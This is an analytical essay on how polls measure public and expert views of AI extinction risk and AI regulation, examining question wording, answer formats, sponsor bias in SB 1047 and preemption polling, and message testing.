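In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Days later, a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. This news may have raised the 73% figure, but general opinion of AI hardly moved. Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

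The wording probably matters more. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause the end of the human race", whereas Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, and something can threaten humanity without ending it. A similar gap existed well before the September news. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). YouGov's stricter question never got above 46% that year.

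The answer options explain some of the rest. In YouGov's online survey, 18% chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding unsure respondents raises YouGov's 45% to 54%, so this could account for about nine of the 28 points.

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So it would be a mistake to quote the 73% as the share of Americans who fear losing control of AI, because many of them may have been thinking of people using it as a weapon.

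The question asked only which worry was greater, so the answers also don't show that most people dismiss the danger from autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people misusing AI, but his poll measured how many people put misuse first, not how much more it worried them.

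### From "concerned" to "believes it is likely"

People can be concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely, or think it likely without being concerned. In the second April 2023 poll, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. At least 20% must therefore have thought it likely without being concerned, perhaps because they trusted God's judgement. The poll's figures for AI were much closer, with 46% concerned about it ending humanity and 44% thinking this at least somewhat likely, but that doesn't show that the same people gave both answers.

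Answers also depend heavily on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, partly to replicate YouGov's work. It estimated that 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten. It also estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. These results are compatible with YouGov's polls that month, in which 46% were concerned.

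More recent polls differ on how many people think extinction is likely. A Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025 found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles reports. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in June 2026, 27% called extinction from AI likely, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). "Somewhat likely" could mean a chance of one in 20 or one in two, so some researchers ask for a number instead.

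News outlets often report these answers as fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were "concerned", nearly half of them only somewhat, but International Business Times ran the headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used even stronger language about a Politico poll, although by the article's own summary the poll found that most Americans accept that AI could destroy humanity.

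In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 45% of respondents were concerned about extinction. When asked to pick the words that described how they felt about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 23% chose "scared". So at least 22% of respondents, or about half of those concerned about extinction, were concerned about it but did not choose "scared".

SmarterArticles also treats the 53% as a settled belief and asks how people are affected by thinking AI may destroy humanity while they continue to use chatbots. Some of the 53% may well live with that contradiction. Others may have answered without having a real opinion, in which case there is little to explain.

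The Argument has better evidence, because it asked the same voters how likely extinction was and which issues mattered most to them. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, while 25% called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2% did both, so most voters who prioritized AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs. The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, since a voter can put the cost of living and health care first and still care about AI. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

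## Asking the public for a probability of extinction

The probability of extinction that members of the public give depends heavily on how pollsters ask for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked the same people about human extinction in two ways, and the typical answer was hundreds of thousands of times smaller the second time.

### The same people, asked twice

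*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, debated threats to humanity and assigned probabilities to them. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States.

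The graduates first answered in percentages. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median for human extinction by 2100 as 5%, compared with 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% for the graduates, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls wondering whether it could simply have asked random people on the internet.

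The institute then surveyed the same sample again, first showing people ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). This time people answered by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | First divided by second |
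|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The last column is 0.05 × 15,000,000 in the top row and 0.02 × 30,000,000 in the bottom row. The second set of answers implies that humanity is 50 times less likely to end this century than any given person is to be killed by lightning.

AI's share of the estimated danger changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. The ratio of medians is a rough measure, but it suggests that people kept some sense of how AI compares with other dangers even though their estimates of the overall danger fell sharply.

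The graduates in the public survey also predicted the year of human extinction, and their median answer was 2500. If that means an even chance of extinction by then, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 is 1 − 0.5^(78/478), or about 11%. That is much closer to 5% than to 1 in 15 million.

However, the graduates also predicted that only nine billion more people would ever be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the nine-billionth would arrive around 2092, four centuries before humanity's predicted end. People probably answered each question separately, but the institute didn't ask for their reasons.

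### What could have caused the drop

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Someone who has just read about odds of 1 in 10 million may choose an answer near that figure. The institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest-probability examples, and Karger says several people chose the lowest number still on offer. The examples therefore seem to have influenced at least some answers. But he points out that those people may only have meant that the risk is very low, in which case their exact figure means little in either version.

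Asking for percentages may also have made the first answers too high. People tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero, 1%, is 150,000 times 1 in 15 million. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extraordinarily unlikely has no convenient way to say so. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, doubts that this matters much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends those surveys, she argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. Her argument also applies to the graduates, because at least half of them put extinction at 5% or more. Rounding to the nearest whole number therefore can't be the main explanation for their answers.

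Some people also answer "50%" when they mean that they don't know, which produces an excess of 50% answers called the fifty-fifty blip. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found a smaller blip when they presented probabilities as numbers, with or without words, than when they used words alone. But the participants were interpreting probabilities, and people who have to give one themselves may behave differently.

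The blip at 50% raises the mean much more than the median. Suppose 10% of a sample type "50" because they have no idea, and everyone else's answers average 5%. The mean nearly doubles, to 9.5%, but the median only moves to about the 56th percentile of the other answers. One precaution is to explain the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not.

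Finally, many people have a poor grasp of small probabilities in any format. Karger thinks they often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

People's estimates of how often various causes kill show a similar problem. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalyses 11 sets of these estimates. When one cause was ten times as common as another, people's estimates typically differed only about threefold. (On logarithmic scales, the median slope of estimated against true frequency was 0.48 instead of 1, and 10^0.48 is about 3.) If people compress the probability of extinction in the same way, a tiny probability could easily come out as a few per cent.

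The 1-in-X format can confuse people as well, because a larger X means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. An alarmed respondent who made that mistake would have typed a very large X and lowered the second median.

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so its design can't separate these explanations. It also asked the same people both questions, and they may have taken the examples as a hint that their first answers were too high. All of these explanations predict lower second answers.

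A split-ballot experiment with six versions could better separate the effects of anchoring and answer format. Half the respondents would answer in percentages and half as 1 in X. Within each half, people would see no examples, examples of fairly common events, or examples of rare ones. If anchoring explains the drop, rare examples should lower the answers in both formats. If the format explains it, 1-in-X answers should be lower even without examples. A "don't know" option would show how many of the 50% answers were guesses.

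The experiment should also include questions with known answers, to find out which version makes people more accurate. Karger tried this informally on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value, which he put at around 1 in 50,000. In her case the example improved the estimate, so we can't assume that examples only mislead people. But there are records of sting deaths and none of human extinctions, so accuracy about stings may not carry over to extinction.

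In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) described the institute's plans to test whether forecasters can reliably compare tiny probabilities. In September 2024, Karger said that in a larger experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, some ways of asking were proving more accurate than others, though only a few hundred people had given forecasts so far. He did not yet know whether examples help people or just anchor them. Atanasov's team does not seem to have published an answer, and Grace says in her FAQ that, to her knowledge, the huge drop has only been observed once. Both the size of the effect and its cause are therefore uncertain.

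### A mode of 1%, a median of 15% and a mean of 26%

Percentages can mislead even when the format stays the same. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. It estimated that 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero.

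These figures all summarize the same answers. Many people gave very low numbers, but the rest varied so widely that half the population answered 15% or higher, and the highest answers raised the mean further. A journalist could report that Americans typically see a 1% chance of extinction or that they see a 26% chance on average, and neither would be false. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution instead.

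The median in Rethink Priorities' poll was more than seven times the 2% that the Forecasting Research Institute got from graduates, although both surveys asked for percentages, used the year 2100 and recruited people on Prolific. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which may explain some of the difference. Rethink Priorities' poll also covered a public statement by AI scientists and executives that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If people read the statement before giving their estimate, it may have raised that estimate.

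The percentages are also hard to reconcile with verbal answers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities used a verbal scale and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". If opinions hadn't changed by June, at least 16% of the population must have considered it "not at all likely" while putting its probability at 15% or more. The April poll used shorter time limits, which may explain part of the overlap. But in the Existential Risk Observatory's own surveys, many people who didn't see AI as an extinction risk at all also gave a probability, sometimes a high one.

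### AI researchers give inconsistent numbers too

Specialists might do better, since they have thought about the subject and use numbers at work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

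Half the researchers, chosen at random, gave the probability that this would be possible within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The others gave the number of years until the probability would reach fixed levels of 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-year group and 17 years in the fixed-probability group.

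A forecaster with a settled view would give the same probability curve in either format, so the question format alone doubled the predicted wait. Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate, so they weighted both equally and arrived at an estimate of 2047.

When they asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved to 2116. This comparison is less clean because the researchers who got the occupations question had first considered four particular jobs, and only those who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

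Questions about extinction gave inconsistent results as well. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

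The inconsistency may be smaller than it looks, because different researchers answered each version and people favour round numbers. Suppose everyone answers either 5% or 10%. The median is 5% if 51% of them answer 5%, but 10% if only 49% do, so a shift of two people in a hundred could double the result. Still, one of the wordings in the 2023 survey also had a median of 10%, while the others stayed at 5%.

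Larger gaps appear when the audience changes along with the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard audience that answered an adapted version of the "future AI advances" question. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The adapted question added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in. The audience had also chosen to attend, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

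### Did the survey of researchers lead them?

Critics think the questions put to AI researchers were biased. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. He objects that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, and he declined to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face adds that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

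Grace replies that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers see extinction as a serious possibility, because the answer is worth knowing. She adds in her FAQ that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of such machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

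That is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were especially likely to take the survey, but it doesn't address Dietterich's main complaint. People who have hardly thought about a subject are probably the most easily led by a question about it. However, his objection about assuming superhuman machines doesn't apply to the extinction questions quoted in the FAQ, which mention only "future AI advances" or loss of control.

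The survey also did not test whether researchers would give far lower answers in the 1-in-X format, since every version asked for a percentage. AI Impacts thinks much lower answers are unlikely because researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. But those researchers may have thought a lot about AI because it worried them, and they may never have compared the probability of extinction with that of a lightning strike. As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the format on experts or superforecasters either.

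### What a probability from a survey can support

The change of format matters most when someone uses the answer in a calculation. With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. The same people gave both probabilities, so someone comparing a safety measure's cost with the public's estimate could justify almost any conclusion by choosing the format.

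Comparing answers is safer than interpreting a single figure, provided that pollsters keep the question the same. If the median rises between two surveys with identical wording, format and sampling, something in public opinion has probably changed, even if nobody knows what the level means. The same goes for differences between groups or between dangers, though the format could still affect some groups more than others. The 5% from AI researchers is good evidence that many of them don't dismiss the danger when asked, but it depends too much on the question to serve as a measurement of the risk.

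## Polls paid for by the two sides of a dispute over AI law

Two polls taken less than a week apart in August 2024 gave opposite results on whether California voters supported SB 1047, an AI safety bill. In *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favoured the bill, reported 65% support and 25% opposition. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported 28% support and 46% opposition. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, conducted that poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill.

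Under SB 1047, companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether the model could cause a catastrophe, and be able to shut it down. California's attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules.

### One bill, two descriptions

AIPI had already polled on the bill in July, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives that poll's full wording. The table compares it with the wording of the Chamber's poll.

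| Part of the question | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that develop advanced AI | "Small startup companies" |
| What they must do | Conduct safety tests | Implement "orders from state bureaucrats" |
| Penalty | Liability if a model causes catastrophic harm and the developer took too few precautions | Potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines |
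| New state agency | Not mentioned | Would "determine how AI models can be developed" |
| Case for the bill | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |
| Case against | Red tape, less innovation, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving with their investment and jobs |
| For / against / neither | 59% / 20% / 22% | 28% / 46% / 26% |
| Net support | +39 | −18 |

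The two net figures are 57 points apart, and chance could explain about 12 points at most.

The Chamber's description was wrong about who would pay. Both questions came before the mid-August amendments, so the relevant text is the July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered companies that took such a model and trained it further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the further training would cost about $30 million, far more than a small startup could afford. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says the claim that the bill applied to startups is potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of it.

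The poll's description of the size of the fines was roughly accurate. Under the version that the California Legislature passed in late August, a first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used for training, and later ones up to 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the fines could reach $10 million and $30 million. But a developer facing fines of that size would already have spent $100 million on training a single model.

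The July text, current at the time, did also create a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. Its tasks included reviewing developers' yearly certifications and updating the definition of a covered model. But developers wrote their own safety plans, and the fines were for breaking the law's requirements, not for ignoring an official's orders.

AIPI's description was more accurate, but it made the bill sound milder than it was. It mentioned liability only for developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Brookings explains that the attorney general could at that stage also sue over negligent safety practices before any harm happened. AIPI's main question also left out the new agency and the rule that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. It presented opponents as accusing the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which is not the best argument against the bill.

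Respondents in both polls heard that the bill might drive companies away and hurt small developers. AIPI attributed these claims to opponents and gave the supporters' case as well. The Chamber stated as fact that startups would face fines under the bill, and gave no reason to support it.

The order of the Chamber's questions probably lowered support for the bill too. Just before the bill question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs in five years, and 80% then said it was very or somewhat important for the state to lead the industry. The bill question came next, and in it they read that the bill might send investment and jobs elsewhere.

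The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the passages on penalties. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill was surprised that such a question had produced only 46% opposition. 28% still supported the bill after reading nothing in its favour.

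We can't tell how much each phrase affected the results, because respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two descriptions and the polls used different samples and answer options. A split-ballot experiment could change one clause at a time, for example by replacing "small startup companies" with "companies that spend over $100 million on a model".

### How firm the support was

AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* called the July result a "decisive public mandate", but later answers in the same survey were less decisive. When asked how their own state legislators should vote, 47% of respondents wanted a vote for the bill, 15% wanted a vote against it, and 38% were not sure, up from 22% earlier in the survey.

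On another question, 60% of respondents said the bill was "just right" rather than too aggressive or not aggressive enough. There was no "not sure" option, and almost everyone answered, so nearly all of the 38% who couldn't say how their legislators should vote must still have rated the bill's strictness. Many of those ratings probably didn't reflect real opinions.

Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, but opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, so net support only went from +39 to +40. The stated margins of error were 5.2 and 4.9 points, which makes the margin for the change in support about 7 points, so chance could explain the whole 6-point rise.

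The August poll also covered changes that the AI company Anthropic wanted. Among voters, 69% preferred enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred making companies liable only afterwards. Voters also favored keeping the Frontier Model Division, by 56% to 16%. AIPI called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood.

Ten days later Wiener amended the bill anyway. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the changes abolished the division and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. AIPI then published another poll, which found 70% support. But that poll, as quoted by The American Prospect, introduced the bill in the same words as in July, so it could not show whether voters minded the amendments.

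### A question that both sides helped to write

After critics attacked its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account from the bill's supporters, calls this an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree.

AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes the survey of 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September. The first question listed safety protocols, audits, certification, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, followed by supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two later questions added more arguments and then the names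 of people and organisations on each side.

| What respondents had to decide | Bill's side | Opponents' side | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | +37 |
| Whose arguments they agreed with, after hearing more of them | 54% | 28% | +26 |
| Which side they agreed with, after hearing who was on it | 48% | 33% | +15 |

The later questions asked which side people agreed with instead of whether they supported the bill. AIPI had made the same switch in July without adding new arguments, and the result barely changed, from 59–20 to 57–16. The switch therefore probably doesn't explain the fall, and the new arguments and names are a more likely cause.

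The names seem to have mattered most to Democrats. Between the second and third questions, the bill's lead fell from 37 points to 18 among Democrats but only from 11 to 9 among Republicans. The named critics included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and the named supporters included Elon Musk. Voters took similar cues from parties in YouGov's experiment on the fictitious Public Affairs Act.

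When both sides write the questions together, it is much harder for either to include a false description or leave out the other's case. The first result was also close to AIPI's earlier ones, which is good evidence that AIPI's own wording had not created most of the support. The Chamber's result looks much more like a product of its question.

A question can still have problems when both its authors agree on it. Agreement bias may have raised the 62%, and the supporters' argument came last, just before people answered. Respondents came from online panels, which carry a risk of bogus answers that Pew has documented. Most had probably never heard of the bill, so even with a fair summary they were giving a first reaction rather than a settled opinion. Ball's objections were about open-source AI and concentrated power, while the Chamber's, about jobs and fines, might have persuaded other voters.

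AIPI also chose the headline. "2.5x" is 62 divided by 25, but the last question gives a ratio of only about 1.5.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention polls. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. By contrast, the Chamber had described the bill to the voters it polled as punishing small companies.

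CalChamber thanked Newsom in its *Statement on Governor's Veto of SB 1047* (2024). Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, responded with a press release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). But a bill's popularity in a poll puts little pressure on a politician if few people base their vote on the issue. In the July survey, 47% said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. Newsom later convened a working group on the most powerful models, and Wiener introduced a new bill in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

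### Polls on stopping states from regulating AI

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led a coalition against the ban and commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the ban in the budget bill.

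In the same poll, 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". This figure is much weaker evidence because people could only agree or disagree, which invites agreement bias, and because someone who just thinks AI is exciting but risky may have agreed with the whole statement.

A plainer question got a result similar to the 59%. The Institute for Family Studies, whose scholars had criticised the ban, asked 763 voters in June whether they supported legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Its *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were against, 18% for and 27% not sure. The question gave no arguments, so the sponsor's views had less chance to affect the answers. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July, as Common Sense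 Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) records.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, wanted a single national policy, and its polls found large majorities for one. In its June poll, the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71% chose "a single national development policy" over "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The figure was again 71% in its November poll, the *National Tracking Poll* (2025). By then some members of Congress wanted to put limits on state AI laws into the annual defence bill.

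Two opponents of those limits also ran polls that month. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, from the Institute for Family Studies, found that 57% of respondents opposed adding the limits to a military spending bill and 19% supported it. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, found that 52% favoured letting states make their own AI laws and 35% opposed it. It also asked people to choose between a national standard that states could not add to and a national minimum that they could add to.

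| Poll in 2025 | Choice offered | For limiting states or a single policy | Against limits or for state policies | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June | Support or oppose blocking state rules for ten years | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| TechNet, June | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, November | Support or oppose blocking state rules through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
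| TechNet, November | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | not offered |
| Demand Progress, November | Allow states their own AI laws or not | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Demand Progress, November | A national standard only, or a national minimum that states can add to | 34% | 53% | 13% |

The TechNet and Demand Progress polls of November were days apart, and their results are more compatible than they look. In Demand Progress's last question, 87% chose an option with a national standard, but respondents disagreed about whether states could go further. TechNet's respondents could not express a view on that, because the choice they were given was between one policy and 50. They also could not choose both state and federal regulation, which 73% wanted in Common Sense Media's poll.

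TechNet's own data suggest that many would have done so. In its November poll, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". So at least 41% of all respondents both chose the single national policy and agreed with this statement. Counting them as supporters of a ban on state laws would be a mistake.

TechNet asked respondents to choose between two options, and 71% chose a national policy. It then asked them 12 more questions, most of them built around arguments for a national policy, mentioning competition with China, the burden on startups and the about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. When TechNet repeated the original question, 75% chose a national policy. *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) reported the 75% but not the 71%. Four points is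 a small rise after so many arguments, so the two options offered probably did far more than the arguments to produce the majority.

Demand Progress's survey also has problems with question order. Before asking about a national minimum, Demand Progress repeatedly told Democrats that Donald Trump and some Republicans were behind the proposal to limit states. The number of respondents had also fallen from 2,257 to 1,529 by that point, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

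In 2026 opponents of a federal bill to limit state laws on AI development polled voters in the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had proposed it. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% of likely voters in Obernolte's California district and 63% in Trahan's Massachusetts district opposed efforts to "weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk. If the survey question also used the word "weaken", the result is little evidence of what voters think of the bill itself. Few people will support weakening protection against a catastrophe, and the bill's backers would say they want one consistent set of rules.

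### The dispute over Blue Rose Research's poll

In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accused the polling firm Blue Rose Research of passing off campaign material as a study of public opinion. ITIF's article, *Polling as Propaganda*, criticizes the firm's slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026).

ITIF is right about one of the main questions. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". The first option got 58% and the second 20%. The choice was lopsided because the downside of the first option was lower company profits, while the downside of the second was lost jobs. There was also no option for people who wanted both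 innovation and help for workers.

ITIF also claims, with less support, that Blue Rose primed respondents by first telling them the economy was "rigged." That language appears in the deck's introduction, which is written for readers, not survey respondents. In a December 2025 survey, Blue Rose asked whether America is rigged for the elite, but it asked the AI questions in separate surveys in January and March. The deck doesn't give the order of questions within each survey, so some priming is possible, but it contains no evidence of the priming ITIF describes.

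One Blue Rose slide shows that 44% of respondents were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, and that 69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried the first result and led with the second, but neither is in the opening summary. ITIF doesn't mention a third result on the same slide, that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% pessimistic. ITIF was itself selective, because it picked the most favourable of the three results.

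The answers on job loss are a better reason for caution. In the March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about this happening for any reason. As with YouGov's questions on extinction, naming AI seems to have made people more concerned than they were about the broader danger.

ITIF's most serious objection is to the deck's final section, which reports tests of more than 1,000 campaign-style videos. Blue Rose measured how much each video increased support for Democrats. The example script claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and the deck cites no source. ITIF calls the exercise "optimizing disinformation". The criticism of the claim is fair, but the deck does not suggest that people watched this video before answering the opinion questions, so the criticism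 is no reason to reject their answers.

### Testing messages instead of opinions

Pollsters who measure existing opinion try to describe an issue without changing anyone's mind. Researchers use message testing to find out what does change people's minds. They typically show a message to one randomly chosen group, show another group nothing or something unrelated, and compare the two groups' answers. If 51% of those who watched a video support the Democrats and 48% of the others do, the video's estimated effect is three percentage points.

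That number doesn't measure how many people agreed with the video beforehand, or whether its claims are true. Using a slanted message isn't a flaw in the method, since the purpose may be to learn how that message affects people. But it is misleading to report the answers it produced as the public's view. The Chamber's poll makes more sense as a message test, because it suggests how voters might react if they heard only the opponents' case. It had no comparison group, though, so it can't show how many people the description turned against the bill.

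Press coverage can blur the difference further. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* presented the lopsided choice between workers and companies as a finding about what Americans think.

Campaigners for AI safety test messages too. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people online in October 2025 to find out which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction.

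The poll used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), alongside different competitors. A message that people pick as most compelling and least compelling equally often scores around zero. Forcing a choice prevents people from calling every message compelling, as they can on a rating scale.

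Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This is compatible with polls in which most people say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, since people can have that concern and still find other messages more compelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about existential risk are ineffective with the general public, which goes further than their data support. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six work well. They had no control group that was shown no messages, and they didn't check whether participants later signed anything.

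Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. The mental health average was well below zero mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the average was about zero. One badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

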